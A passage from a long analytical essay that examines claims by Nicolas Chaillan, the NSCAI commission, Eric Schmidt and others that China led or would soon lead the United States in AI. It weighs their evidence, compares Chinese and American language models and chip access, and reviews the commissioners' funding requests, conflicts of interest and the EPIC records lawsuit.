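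He withdrew only part of what he had said. In the same post, as printed by Verdict, he insisted that China was "leading in AI and Cyber NOW", not in ten years "as some BS reports mention". He added that 750-page government-funded reports always tell people they have more time than they do, according to The Next Web's *Sorry former Pentagon expert, but China is nowhere near winning* (2021). He was almost certainly referring to the AI commission's final report. His corrected view was that China was ahead but the United States could still recover, whereas the commission thought the United States still led but might lose that lead.

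### His reasons for a Chinese lead

Chaillan gave several reasons in the letter, the interviews and the LinkedIn posts. The table lists the main ones.

| Reason | Country it concerns | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| China has a far larger population | China | Why China was behind for decades with the same advantage |
| Chinese companies have to work with the state | China | Whether their AI is any good and whether the army uses it |
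| Chinese companies are making "massive investment" in AI | China | How much, and what they got for it |
| Chinese companies ignore ethics | China | Whether this gave them better systems |
| Google is reluctant to work with the Pentagon | United States | Whether other American companies could fill the gap |
| The Pentagon spends on the wrong things, such as the F-35 fighter | United States | Whether China spends more wisely |
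| Military IT is slow and badly led, and cyber defenses are weak | United States | Whether the Chinese military does better |

Some of these are reasons to expect China to do well and the rest to expect the Pentagon to do badly, but none is evidence about a Chinese AI system.

Two of Chaillan's claims were also open to factual dispute. Google Cloud told The Hill that it was working on many government projects, including some with the Defense Department. Chaillan complained to The Washington Times that Congress wanted the Pentagon to spend "50 to 60%" of its AI funding on ethics, but the newspaper gave no source for the figure. Verdict noted that China had issued its own ethical guidelines for AI that same month.

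Chaillan appealed to direct knowledge once, when he said that American technology workers "don't see the classified stuff we see". He may well have read intelligence reports that supported him, but the public could not check them, and others with access to secret material had reached different conclusions. Schmidt, for example, had referred senators to a classified report that February and still thought the United States was a year or two ahead.

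Others supplied some of the evidence missing from Chaillan's statement. Michael Orme, an analyst at the research company GlobalData, told Verdict that "the guy's right" and pointed to Wu Dao 2.0, an AI model that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had recently unveiled. Because Wu Dao 2.0 is a Chinese system, it is more relevant than anything on Chaillan's own list, but its existence does not show that it was better than American models. The War Zone reported that Chinese fighter pilots were training against AI opponents in simulators. It also reported that the US Air Force was testing AI in simulated dogfights, so the example suggests similar efforts more than a Chinese lead.

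### Raj Iyer's denial

The Army's chief information officer, Raj Iyer, called the claim "absolutely not true" at an Army conference that week, as reported in Breaking Defense's *‘Absolutely Not True’* (2021). He argued that the Pentagon worked closely with industry and shared information with allies, while the Chinese were "operating in a vacuum" and relied on cyberattacks to learn what America had. He said "we have the best AI technology" when the military, the intelligence agencies, the rest of the government and their industrial partners were counted together. He conceded that China was very good at using AI to control its people.

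Iyer offered no more evidence about Chinese systems than Chaillan had, and his claim about a "vacuum" is hard to believe. Chinese teams had been building on language models that Google published, and Chinese and American researchers often wrote papers together. His claim that America had the best technology is more convincing, but he was counting private companies, and Chaillan's complaint was that the Pentagon failed to use what those companies had. It is quite possible that the Army had very little AI even if America had the best.

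Chaillan's reply was mostly personal. He called Iyer "incompetent", told him to resign, and accused him of wasting money on a separate Army cloud and software platform when the Air Force already had better ones. More relevantly, he accused Iyer of pretending that Army systems had AI "baked-in from the get-go", which he called "a joke" that everyone in the department knew about. Chaillan was in a good position to judge American weapons, but his claim about them was not evidence of whether China's were better.

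The Next Web dismissed the whole warning as "propaganda". It compared Google's market value of more than a trillion dollars with about $55 billion for Baidu, one of China's leading AI companies. This is also poor evidence, because investors value Google largely for its advertising business. The article then claimed that the United States led the world in AI in every domain, which overstates the US lead. That April, Robert Work had judged China to be ahead in data, applications and integration.

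### How slow adoption could cost the United States its lead

Chaillan's case is much stronger as an argument about adoption. He told The Washington Times that SpaceX could update its software in a day, while the government took one to five years. Delays that long can cancel out a lead in research.

Suppose that American AI was two years ahead of Chinese AI, the upper end of Schmidt's estimate, but that the Pentagon took five years to put new technology into service and the Chinese military took two. In 2021, American forces would have been using American technology from 2016. Chinese forces would have been using Chinese technology from 2019, which would have been about as good as American technology from 2017, so they would have been a year ahead. More generally, a country with weaker technology can have the better-equipped army if its advantage in speed of adoption is bigger than its lag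 in research.

The Chinese figure is the weak point, because Chaillan gave no estimate of the Chinese military's delays. His estimate of the American military's delays deserves some weight, since he had spent three years watching it adopt software. If the Chinese military had also needed five years, it would have been two years behind. Elsa Kania had found in 2019 that it too was struggling with data, talent and organization.

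The argument also does not show that the contest was over, because a government can shorten a delay. Chaillan wrote in his letter that he could have fixed the Pentagon's enterprise IT in six months if his superiors had given him the authority. If he was right, the situation was far from hopeless.

The Council on Foreign Relations commentary *U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Is Still Possible*, published on 28 October 2021, asked what being first in AI would mean and whether it mattered. It argued that any advantage from being first would be "unsustainable", because private companies drove the technology and published much of their work, which rivals could copy quickly. Google had released its TensorFlow software in 2015, for example, and OpenAI had published its language model GPT-2 in 2019. On this view, the contest could not have been over in 2021, because whoever was behind could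 soon obtain the same tools.

But if everyone has the same tools, the country that uses them best will win, which was close to Chaillan's own point. The commentary rejected his conclusion but accepted much of his complaint. It cited the 2018 National Defense Strategy's view that success goes to the country that "better integrates" a technology rather than the one that develops it first. It also criticized the Pentagon for leaving much of its data unlabelled, uncleaned and scattered.

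The assumption about openness was already less safe than it looked, because OpenAI had not released the trained parameters of GPT-3, its next model, in 2020. If more companies did the same, a lead in research would last longer, and fast adoption would do less to make up for being behind.

### How the quotation spread

Reuters picked up the interview at once. Its first story, by Faulconbridge, began by saying that the United States "has already lost the artificial intelligence battle to China", a claim it attributed to the Pentagon's former software chief. A later version, which the Taipei Times (2021) ran on its front page on 12 October, began with "China has won". It also mentioned Western intelligence assessments that China would probably dominate AI and other technologies "within a decade or so". This forecast fits badly with the claim that China had already won.

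Some news coverage exaggerated Chaillan's position. Computing's *China is beating USA in AI race, says ex-Pentagon software chief* called him the Pentagon's first chief software officer. The headline of DW's *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says* (2021) could make a reader think he was a former secretary of defense. DW's photo caption stated without attribution that the United States had already lost.

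RT, the Russian state broadcaster, used the headline *'It's already over'*, followed by the claim that the Pentagon's former software chief "admits" that America has lost, which presents one man's opinion as a confession. RT had little need to distort anything else, since Reuters had already reported the claim in almost the same words, and RT's article gave his Air Force title correctly. NewsSniffer, which saves successive versions of news articles, recorded that RT expanded the story after about an hour with complaints from Chaillan's resignation letter. The version from eight days later still had no correction, although Chaillan had posted his own by then.

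The correction mostly reached readers of the defense and technology press. Breaking Defense put it in parentheses, The War Zone added an update, Verdict and The Next Web quoted it at length, and Overt Defense made it the headline. The articles by The Hill, DW and Computing do not include it, but they appeared very early, so at worst their editors failed to add it later. The omission is harder to excuse in the Council on Foreign Relations commentary, which quoted "already over" more than two weeks after Chaillan had denied saying that America had lost.

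### Ask Sage and his later statements

After the interview, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall invited Chaillan to discuss his concerns, *The Washington Times* reported, and Chaillan said he had agreed to serve as an unpaid consultant. He had told the *Financial Times* that he would testify to Congress within weeks, and he wanted part of any hearing to be public. Later articles about his career do not mention any testimony, so it may never have happened.

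Chaillan also had a business interest in the subject. In October 2021 his LinkedIn profile listed him as founder and chief technology officer of Prevent Breach, a cybersecurity company that sold to federal agencies, according to Verdict. In 2023 he founded Ask Sage, which gives government users secure access to large language models from several companies.

His clearest later statement about China came that September, when the Space Force temporarily barred its staff from using government data in web-based generative AI tools without approval. "Clearly, this is going to put us years behind China," he wrote to senior officials, in an email that Bloomberg obtained and Stars and Stripes (2023) reprinted. The ban affected about 500 users of Ask Sage, so he was also defending his own customers' access. The Space Force planned to issue new guidance within 30 days, and so short a pause in one small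 service seems unlikely to put the country years behind. The email also seems to conflict with his 2021 claim that China already led, because he now described falling years behind as something that had yet to happen.

Chaillan made a more measured case in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Pumps the Brakes on ChatGPT-Like Technology With Temporary Ban*, arguing that any delay risked losing ground to rivals such as China. He also warned that a ban would push people to use AI less securely on their personal devices, which is a sensible objection regardless of what China does.

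ClearanceJobs (2025) reported that Ask Sage had won an Army contract worth up to $49 million over five years, and that in November 2025 the defense contractor BigBear.ai agreed to buy it for about $250 million and make Chaillan its chief technology officer. The sale closed on 31 December, according to the company's announcement, *BigBear.ai Finalizes 250M Acquisition of Ask Sage*. GovCon Wire's *Kevin McAleenan Highlights BigBear.ai’s Strong Financial Position in 2025 Financial Report* reported that Chaillan stepped down in March 2026 but stayed on as an adviser. In April he told Fortune (2026) that secure AI for the government was "probably a $2 billion market right now".

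By then the Pentagon had become his competitor. On 9 December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a free service offering commercial AI models to its whole workforce of about three million, and within two months 1.1 million people had used it. These figures come from Koppelman and Spendley's *Did The Pentagon-OpenAI Deal Kill BigBear?*, and a fund affiliated with its publisher was betting against BigBear.ai's shares. Chaillan called the launch "beyond stupid, wasteful and moronic" and complained that users had to start again whenever they switched models. He had attacked the Pentagon in 2021 for adopting technology too slowly, and now wrote that "at least they're moving", but "in the wrong direction". None of his posts that Koppelman and Spendley quoted mentioned China.

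## What the evidence had in common and what it left out

Chaillan offered no evidence about any particular Chinese AI system. The other officials and advisers gave far more evidence, but little of it was about AI systems either. They mostly counted inputs, such as money and graduates, or outputs, such as papers, patents and users.

| Warning | What most of its evidence counted | Closest it came to comparing AI systems |
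|---|---|---|
| Schmidt | Papers, research spending, supercomputers, 5G stations | A remark that Chinese face recognition was generations ahead |
| Allison and Schmidt | Users, graduates, patents, investment | Tests of face recognition, reading and Go |
| AI commission | Research spending, papers, startups, doctorates | Praise for Chinese "pathfinding advances" in language and face recognition, without scores |
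| Pentagon leaders and Work | China's published goals; Work's judgment of six elements | A simulated dogfight won by an American system, with no Chinese entry |
| Chaillan | Population, investment, his own experience of the Pentagon | None |

Comparing two AI systems requires giving them the same task and scoring the results. Allison and Schmidt did more of this than anyone else, so their essay, despite its faults, has the best evidence of what Chinese engineers could build.

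### Jeffrey Ding's objection to counting

Jeffrey Ding, who studied Chinese AI at Oxford, objected to this kind of evidence in June 2019, before most of the warnings. His testimony is in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019). He blamed the "AI abstraction problem", meaning that people used "AI" for everything from fuzzy mathematics to drone swarms, which made the term too vague to measure. His clearest example was a House subcommittee's 2018 white paper, which warned that China's rapidly growing investment in AI threatened American leadership but cited only China's spending on research of every kind. Five months after Ding testified, the AI commission put the same sort of figure first in its list of worrying trends, though it labelled it correctly.

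Ding's remedy was to measure quality as well as volume. China's patent office received more first filings in AI than any other, but inventors went on to file only 4 percent of those applications in other countries, compared with 32 percent of those first filed in the United States. China also published more AI papers than the United States, but in 2016 the average Chinese paper received 15 percent fewer citations than the world average, while the average American paper received 83 percent more. One Chinese survey found that China had half as many AI workers as the United States. A Canadian company, using a stricter definition, estimated that China had 2 percent of the world's AI experts and the United States had 41 percent.

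He also distinguished finished products from the software they were built on. China's AI startups had raised more money than America's in 2017, but a Chinese government white paper found that 66 percent of open-source AI software was developed mainly in the United States and only 13 percent in China. A well-funded Chinese startup could therefore still be building on tools from Google or Facebook.

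Ding concluded that China was not "poised to overtake" the United States, a stronger claim than his evidence supports. Most of his figures describe 2015 to 2018, and a large American lead in 2018 does not rule out a Chinese lead in 2028. His better measures were still mostly counts. A patent filed in several countries is probably worth more than one filed only in China, but counting either kind does not show whose translation software makes fewer mistakes.

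Three researchers at Georgetown made a similar case in January 2020, the month of Schmidt's House testimony. In *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence*, Imbrie, Kania and Laskai (2020) wrote that no single formula could decide who was winning. They warned that counts of papers and patents could be "limited or even misleading", partly because the Chinese state paid people to publish. The size of the talent gap could also depend on who was counted. In their figures, which came from Tsinghua University in Beijing, China's whole AI workforce was 64 percent as large as America's (18,232 people to 28,536), but its top tier was only 18 percent as large (977 to 5,518).

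Imbrie and colleagues also found two results that help the officials' case. Baidu's language model ERNIE had achieved the highest score to date on one assessment, and in June 2018 a team from the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology had won a computer vision contest. The contest win did not show that China could field a weapon, but it was much better evidence of skill than the Chinese drone makers' advertising that Esper relied on 17 months later in his speech to the commission's conference.

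### Where the commission's footnotes lead

In the January 2021 draft of its final report, NSCAI wrote that China was "already an AI peer" in some areas of research and applications. The footnote cites only the August 2020 Belfer Center essay that Schmidt, the commission's chair, wrote with Allison.

The draft's next sentence was the forecast that China could surpass the United States within a decade. Its footnote cites the Global AI Index, which put the United States far ahead and supported the forecast only with one sentence by Tortoise Media about unnamed experts.

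In March 2021 NSCAI used the word "peer" again, this time without a source, in Schmidt and Work's letter at the front of its final report. The report's executive summary includes the forecast but has no footnotes. The online summary of chapter 9 has notes, but they cite neither the essay nor the index. These omissions don't show that the commissioners had stopped relying on either source, because letters and summaries often leave out notes, and NSCAI still appealed to "the leading indexes" in chapter 9.

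The footnote citing the essay gave readers no independent reason to believe the claim. Anyone who looked it up would have found the opinion of Schmidt, the commission's chair, and the figures on phone payments and patents that he and Allison had used to support it. The citation was not improper. The note names Schmidt, experts often cite their own work, and the commissioners toned down the essay's description of China as a "full-spectrum" peer. Several commissioners also worked in AI and could judge Chinese research for themselves.

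The forecasts were not very independent of each other either. Apart from Beijing's own target of 2030, the officials and advisers took their published dates for a Chinese lead mainly from Tortoise's sentence about experts and the straight lines that Cady and Etzioni fitted to citation counts. Schmidt used both in his House testimony. The commission used the citation forecast in 2019 and Tortoise's index in 2021, and Allison and Schmidt used the citation forecast in their essay. Even Imbrie and colleagues quoted the citation forecast, a few lines before warning that such indicators could mislead. A member of Congress who heard all these warnings could easily have thought that several groups had studied the question and reached the same answer.

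### The disagreement over data

The warnings conflicted most clearly over data. NSCAI wrote in its interim report that the advantage of having more data "may be overstated". A month later, Allison argued in The National Interest that data would decide who gained most from existing AI methods, and Work later listed data as one of three areas where China led.

Work's position is fairly easy to reconcile with the interim report, because China can have more data than the United States without getting much better AI from it. Allison and Schmidt's essay is harder to reconcile, because their argument depended on data being decisive, which the commissioners doubted. Schmidt may have changed his mind within a month, but more likely he had signed a compromise among 15 people that did not fully reflect his own view.

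Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding had made this objection a year earlier in *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, their November 2018 review of Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers*. They argued that a set of data is mostly useful for questions related to that data. Data from Chinese street cameras would help with face recognition, but it was "far from clear" that it would affect the military balance. Employees of Tencent, which owns WeChat, had also revealed that the company struggled to combine data from its departments. Zwetsloot and colleagues accepted that China had much more data than the United States.

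Imbrie and colleagues thought neither country had an overall advantage in data, because the comparison depended on what the data was used for. The most valuable American technology companies earned most of their revenue abroad, while their Chinese counterparts earned nearly all of theirs in China, so the American companies had at least as many users of different nationalities as the Chinese ones. American military sensors also collected more data, in more places and with greater precision, than those of any rival. By some accounts, the Pentagon had more detailed information on its potential enemies' forces than on its own. But much of this data was scattered among incompatible systems or in a form nobody could use, so the United States may have been behind in using military data even though it collected more.

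None of the officials could have known in 2019 what kind of data would matter most for language models. OpenAI trained GPT-3 mainly on text from public web pages and books. It started with about 45 terabytes of compressed web text and kept 570 gigabytes after filtering. Huawei later collected nearly 80 terabytes of Chinese text for a similar model and kept 1.1 terabytes. Both companies discarded about 99 percent of the text they collected, and neither needed mobile payment records.

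### GPT-3 and its Chinese successors

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, was the best public evidence that year that the United States led in language models. It could translate, answer questions and write passable articles after seeing only a few examples of each task. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns in training. The best-known Chinese model of the same type at the end of 2020, from Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, had 2.6 billion.

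The commissioners mentioned GPT-3 in their January draft but did not use it to compare the two countries. This was a real omission, because the draft was about who was ahead. Schmidt's House testimony and the interim report came before GPT-3, so this criticism does not apply to them.

Chinese developers then produced two models that seemed to close the gap. Huawei and its partners announced PanGu-Alpha in late April 2021, about two weeks after Work's briefing. In June the Beijing Academy unveiled Wu Dao 2.0, which an analyst cited that autumn when defending Chaillan.

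| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters | Share of parameters used on each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI (US) | May 2020 | 175 billion | All |
| Switch Transformer | Google (US) | January 2021 | 1.6 trillion | A small part |
| PanGu-Alpha | Huawei (China) | April 2021 | 200 billion | All |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | Beijing Academy (China) | June 2021 | 1.75 trillion | A small part |

Going by parameters alone, China had passed GPT-3 within 11 months and had a model ten times its size within 13. But a parameter count shows how much a model could store, not how much it has learned. That also depends on how much text it has studied. A common rule of thumb puts the number of calculations needed for training at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

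- **GPT-3**: 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ calculations
- **PanGu-Alpha**: 6 × 200 billion parameters × roughly 40 billion tokens ≈ 4.8 × 10²² calculations

So the slightly larger Chinese model had received only about 15 percent as much training. Huawei's researchers also took most of their published test results from much smaller versions, with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters. In 2022, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, showed that training on more text can make up for a model's smaller size. Its model with 70 billion parameters, trained on far more text than usual, beat its 280-billion-parameter model with about the same amount of computing.

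Wu Dao 2.0's size was misleading for another reason. It was a "mixture of experts", a model made up of many smaller networks that sends each token to only one or a few of them, so its developers could add parameters without adding much calculation per token. Google had used the same method for a model of nearly the same size five months earlier, so Wu Dao 2.0 was not clear evidence that China led even in size. The Beijing Academy reported record results on nine tests but did not publish the full technical account that outsiders would have needed to check them.

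Language also made a direct comparison difficult. GPT-3 was trained mostly on English text and PanGu-Alpha mostly on Chinese, so a fair test would have needed equivalent questions in both languages. The two Chinese models do show that large organizations in China had understood the importance of GPT-3 and could build something similar in about a year. This fits fairly well with Schmidt's estimate, in February 2021, that the United States was one or two years ahead, but not with Chaillan's claim that the contest was over.

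### Who had the computing power

Training models of this size takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks, so access to those chips better indicated who could build the next one than the number of computer science graduates did. Schmidt had counted supercomputers rather than these chips, and Work had said the United States led in hardware but gave no figures for the processors used in AI.

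Imbrie and colleagues had covered chips well in January 2020. American companies had nearly half of the $469 billion world chip market and dominated the design of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers trained most AI. Companies from Taiwan, the United States and South Korea made nearly all high-end AI chips, and almost all the equipment for making them came from American, Dutch and Japanese firms. Chinese AI chips had succeeded mainly at inference, which means running an already trained model. For training, developers still relied mostly on GPUs from the American company NVIDIA.

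The study left open whether Huawei could compete with NVIDIA in training. PanGu-Alpha was some evidence that it could, because Huawei trained the model on 2,048 of its own Ascend 910 processors. But the Taiwanese company TSMC had manufactured those chips, and American export rules forced it to stop supplying Huawei in September 2020. Although China could design a chip for training large models, it could not yet make a comparable one at home in large numbers.

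OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on NVIDIA chips in a cluster that Microsoft provided. Most Chinese companies could still buy NVIDIA's best chips in 2021, so they were not shut out of this kind of work. But they depended on American permission to keep buying them, a weakness that counts of papers, patents and users do not measure.

### What the officials could say in reply

Defense planners have good reason to care about trends, because new weapons and factories take many years to build and a test of the best systems in 2021 would have been little help in predicting 2030. Research volume can also grow before quality does. Chinese researchers had published many weak papers for years, but by 2017 they had almost as many papers accepted at one of the leading AI conferences as Americans did. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, in an article on its annual AI Index, also described the two countries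 as "peer nations when it comes to the study of AI." All this supports the claim that China *could* overtake the United States, but not the claim that it already had.

Public evidence may also have understated what China could do. Imbrie and colleagues noted that Chinese experts closely followed American AI research and translated it, while few American AI specialists did the same for Chinese work. An American who relied on English sources could easily have missed important Chinese work.

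The officials may have had secret evidence as well. The commissioners thanked the intelligence agencies in 2019 for answering their questions, and Schmidt later referred senators to a classified report. Such evidence could have justified a stronger warning about the Chinese armed forces, which had reason to hide their best equipment. It was probably less important for judging language models, because Huawei and the Beijing Academy publicized theirs.

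## The institutions and interests behind the warnings

When Congress created the AI commission in 2018, the first subject it listed for study was the competitiveness of the United States in AI. Competitiveness is relative, so the commissioners needed a rival for comparison, and China was the obvious choice. The law also required three reports with recommendations for action, including ways "to more effectively organize the Federal Government", as McFadden (2019) noted in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, a court ruling on the commission's records. A commission with these instructions would have found it awkward to report that American policy was fine. But Congress had not told the commissioners how big the Chinese threat was, and they were free to conclude that the American lead was safe.

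### What the commission asked for

In its final report, NSCAI asked Congress to double federal spending on AI research outside defense every year, from roughly $1 billion in 2020 to $32 billion in 2026. Schmidt and Work suggested "perhaps $35 billion" for American chip factories and described $40 billion for AI research as "a modest down payment". They expected "hundreds of billions" in federal spending in the coming years, and compared this with the interstate highways, which had cost $96 billion in today's money. The smaller requests ranged from $1 billion for a ten-year intelligence research program to $1 million for the State Department to track public opinion, according to The Washington Times (2021).

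The table sets the main warnings beside the requests that went with them.

| Warning | What the commission wanted |
|---|---|
| China is able to pass the United States in AI within a decade if trends do not change | $32 billion a year for AI research outside defense by 2026; a National Technology Foundation |
| One plant in Taiwan makes most of the world's cutting-edge chips | About $35 billion for American chip factories |
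| The government is not organized to compete | A Technology Competitiveness Council led by the vice president |
| The government has too few people who understand AI | A Digital Service Academy, a civilian reserve of technologists, and a digital corps like the Army's medical corps |
| The armed forces could lose their technical advantage within a decade | Shared digital infrastructure, faster purchasing and "AI readiness" by 2025 |

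A warning can be true even if it comes with a request for money. The commissioners may have been worried, or they may have sounded worried to get funding, and their report could look much the same either way. The only way to tell whether their warnings were true is to check the claims themselves. The chip warning depends on where the factories are, which anyone can look up. The forecast about China is much harder to check, and it supported the largest request for research money.

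The requests may also have influenced what the commissioners emphasized. In their opening letter, which reads as the most promotional part of the report, Schmidt and Work named the biggest sums and wrote more about China's progress than about the American lead.

### The companies on the commission

Four of the 15 commissioners worked for large technology companies that sold to the government. Safra Catz was chief executive of Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon Web Services, Eric Horvitz directed Microsoft's research laboratories, and Andrew Moore led Google's cloud AI business. The member list compiled by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy advocacy group, also includes two technology investors, a consultant who had run Pentagon purchasing, and several academics and laboratory researchers.

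In *Playing Both Sides*, an analysis for EPIC, Winters (2022) argued that these companies stood to profit from the commission's recommendations. This is plausible for some proposals but not for others. NSCAI wanted a national research infrastructure that would give scientists access to cloud computing. All four companies sold cloud computing, so at least one would probably have been a supplier. None of the four ran chip factories, so the $35 billion would mostly have gone to other companies. A government academy for technologists might even have competed with them for staff.

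When the commission approved its report in March 2021, a questioner raised the appearance of bias. According to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds*, Horvitz replied that the commission had consulted academics and civil society groups, and that he had abstained from developing the recommendations on the government's relations with the private sector. His abstention addressed his most obvious conflict of interest, but not the broader problem that people who sell AI are likely to think, perhaps sincerely, that the government should buy more of it.

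The commission's main complaint was that the government was bad at adopting AI. Executives who had put AI to use in large organizations knew more about that than most of the academics Congress could have appointed instead.

### Project Maven

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a drone video program that was the Pentagon's best-known AI project, and Google eventually pulled out (Tech Brew, 2020). Congress created the AI commission that same year. One of its members came from Google, which had just left Maven, and its chairman had led Google for years.

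The controversy over Maven made the comparison with China more useful to people who wanted Silicon Valley to work with the armed forces. A slide prepared for the commission in May 2019 contrasted the American controversy with the stance of executives at Tencent and Alibaba, who had "proudly voiced public support" for helping their government with national security. Engineers who saw Maven only as a weapons project may well have refused to work on it, but might have reconsidered if they heard that Chinese engineers were already doing the same work for China.

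Google's withdrawal from Project Maven is weak evidence about who was ahead. It was one company leaving one project, and Microsoft and Amazon kept large cloud contracts with defense and intelligence agencies. Statements by Chinese executives are not very informative either, since it would have been risky for them to say anything else.

### China as an argument against antitrust action and regulation

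Technology companies also used China to argue against breaking them up. In April 2018, a news photographer photographed the notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had brought to a Senate hearing. If a senator proposed splitting up Facebook, he planned to reply that this would strengthen Chinese companies. The argument is that only very large companies can afford the data, computing power and researchers needed to compete with China.

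The commission's work gives this argument limited support. Schmidt and Work expected that only a few big companies and powerful states would be able to make the largest breakthroughs, but the commissioners considered this concentration an American weakness. Someone who accepted everything the commission wrote about China could still have favored antitrust action.

Schmidt made a similar argument about regulation in a December 2021 interview. He said the government should wait "until something bad happens" before regulating AI, because rules would slow American companies down while China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation". But according to the same May 2019 slides in the commission's files, Beijing had frozen approvals of new video games, causing Tencent's first fall in revenue in ten years, and had temporarily forced ByteDance's apps out of Chinese app stores. These were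 not rules about AI, but they show that Beijing was willing to hold back its own technology companies.

### Schmidt's investments

Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts made the main accusation about Schmidt's American investments in a letter to Defense Secretary Austin, which Senator Warren's office (2022) published that December. She wrote that Schmidt had "a clear conflict of interest" because the commission's recommendations could direct money to him and his business partners, who had invested more than $2 billion in AI companies. Her evidence came from press investigations, mainly by CNBC and Protocol:

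- **Rebellion Defense**: Schmidt's venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, invested in this company, which the Air Force selected for contracts worth up to $950 million. That figure is a ceiling, and Warren did not state how much the Air Force had paid.
- **Duality Technologies**: The same firm invested in this company, which won contracts from DARPA while Schmidt chaired the commission.
- **Beacon**: Schmidt personally invested in this logistics company, which used AI to help businesses ship freight. Warren acknowledged that he had disclosed the investment to the government, although the public learned of it only later.

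Warren also cited ProPublica's report that Google had won a $17 million Pentagon subcontract for image recognition software, almost certainly its work on Maven. The subcontract came a year after Schmidt's role on the Defense Innovation Board had let him see how the Pentagon used such services.

Schmidt's ethics disclosure form would be the best evidence on his other holdings, but the government withheld its contents. EPIC (2021) discovered that the form ran to 38 pages, when such forms usually have a dozen at most. The length shows that he had a lot to disclose, but not whether any of his holdings affected his advice or whether he withdrew from decisions that could have made him money.

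Warren asked Austin whether the Pentagon had given Schmidt any waivers from ethics rules or told him to step aside from particular matters. She makes a good case in her letter that his public advice and private investments overlapped, but she does not establish that he broke the law.

The claims about Schmidt's Chinese investments came mainly from *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry While Warning U.S*, which the Tech Transparency Project, a nonprofit watchdog, published in April 2024. Tax filings showed that a foundation controlled by Schmidt and his wife put nearly $17 million into the Gaoling Feeder fund in 2019, while he chaired the commission. That fund passed its money to one run by Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese investment firm. The project listed Alibaba and Baidu among the Hillhouse fund's investments and noted that the commission's final report had called Hillhouse a "$60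 billion behemoth".

A Hillhouse spokesperson told Quartz that the portfolio contained no Chinese AI companies and had never held "any pure AI companies". The word "pure" could exclude Alibaba and Baidu, which develop AI but make most of their money from other things. Schmidt and his philanthropic venture, Schmidt Futures, did not immediately respond to Quartz. When Bloomberg reported earlier that another family foundation held shares in Tencent and Alibaba, his spokesperson said that a third-party manager had chosen them. That is a reasonable explanation for those shares, but it did not address Gaoling Feeder.

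The Tech Transparency Project also obtained emails about Schmidt's November 2019 trip to China. Someone on his private staff had asked the commission's employees whom he might meet "in a personal capacity" to talk about AI, and a research director replied that they would be happy to help. Federal rules bar officials like Schmidt from using subordinates' working time for private purposes, so the request was at least questionable. The emails do not show whom the employees suggested. In Beijing, Schmidt told a former deputy foreign minister that the United States should treat China as a competitor, not an enemy, according to a summary by Tsinghua University. He told Congress something similar two months later.

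These two sets of investments would have given Schmidt opposite incentives. An investor in American defense companies gains if Washington fears China, whereas an investor in Chinese technology has reason to play down the danger, since alarm can lead to sanctions and export controls. The sums also differed greatly. The $17 million was less than a thousandth of Schmidt's fortune, which the Tech Transparency Project estimated at $19 billion. The American investments are therefore the more serious concern for anyone who suspects him of exaggerating.

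Schmidt also kept advising on China. The Wire China's *The Bridge Builder* (2022) reported that in 2020 he assembled a group to develop China technology policy for the next administration. After the commission closed in October 2021, he continued its work through a nonprofit, the Special Competitive Studies Project, and he was still its chair and main funder in 2025, according to Fortune (2025). At least a dozen of the commission's staff moved there, including its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari. The nonprofit was modeled on a Cold War study group set up by the Rockefellers, which Bajraktari said Schmidt had liked for its "focus on a competitor". An organization set up to focus on competition with China has little reason to say that the competition has eased.

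### The lawsuit over secrecy

The commission worked almost entirely in private for its first year. Its members held five full meetings and received more than 100 briefings, none of them open to the public. EPIC asked for records and access to meetings, and sued in September 2019 when it got neither.

The government argued that the commission was not an "agency" and so did not have to release records under the Freedom of Information Act. Judge Trevor McFadden rejected this argument on 3 December 2019 because Congress had called the commission an "establishment in the executive branch", a category the act covers. He also pointed out that Congress had expressly exempted a different commission, on cybersecurity, in the same defense law but had not exempted the AI commission.

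The government then argued that a body covered by that act could not also be subject to the open-meetings law for advisory committees. The judge disagreed again in June 2020. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he ruled that the commission had to release old records on request and also announce its meetings and open them to the public. He compared it to Janus, the Roman god whose two faces look back and forward. He dismissed some of EPIC's other claims, which relied on a third law. The two sides settled in July 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021).

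The commissioners wrote their interim report behind closed doors but approved the final one at a public meeting. The rulings were about procedure and had no bearing on whether the commission was right about China. They are useful for judging the warnings mainly because EPIC obtained papers showing what the commissioners heard in private.

### What the commission's slides said about China

NSCAI's *Chinese Tech Landscape Overview* (May 2019) is a long slide presentation with no named author. Some of the slides seem to have been written originally for Google employees, because they contain links in the format of Google's internal network and include a warning that competitors "won't always look like other search engines". If so, the commission got part of its picture of China from a company that competed with Chinese firms.

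The author divided the life of a technology into creation, adoption and iteration (improvement through use). America led in creation, but China adopted technology much faster because it had fewer old systems to replace, a huge and densely populated consumer market, and a government that openly supported new technology.

Mobile payments were the main example. PayPal had pioneered digital payments in America, but payment apps in China handled $12.8 trillion in 2018, compared with $578 billion for PayPal. The author attributed the gap to China's lack of credit cards and its enormous demand for online shopping, and did not present it as a victory for Chinese AI. Seven months later, in the essay he wrote with Schmidt's help, Allison used a similar comparison as evidence that China had become a full peer in AI, although the commission Schmidt chaired already had a better explanation in its files.

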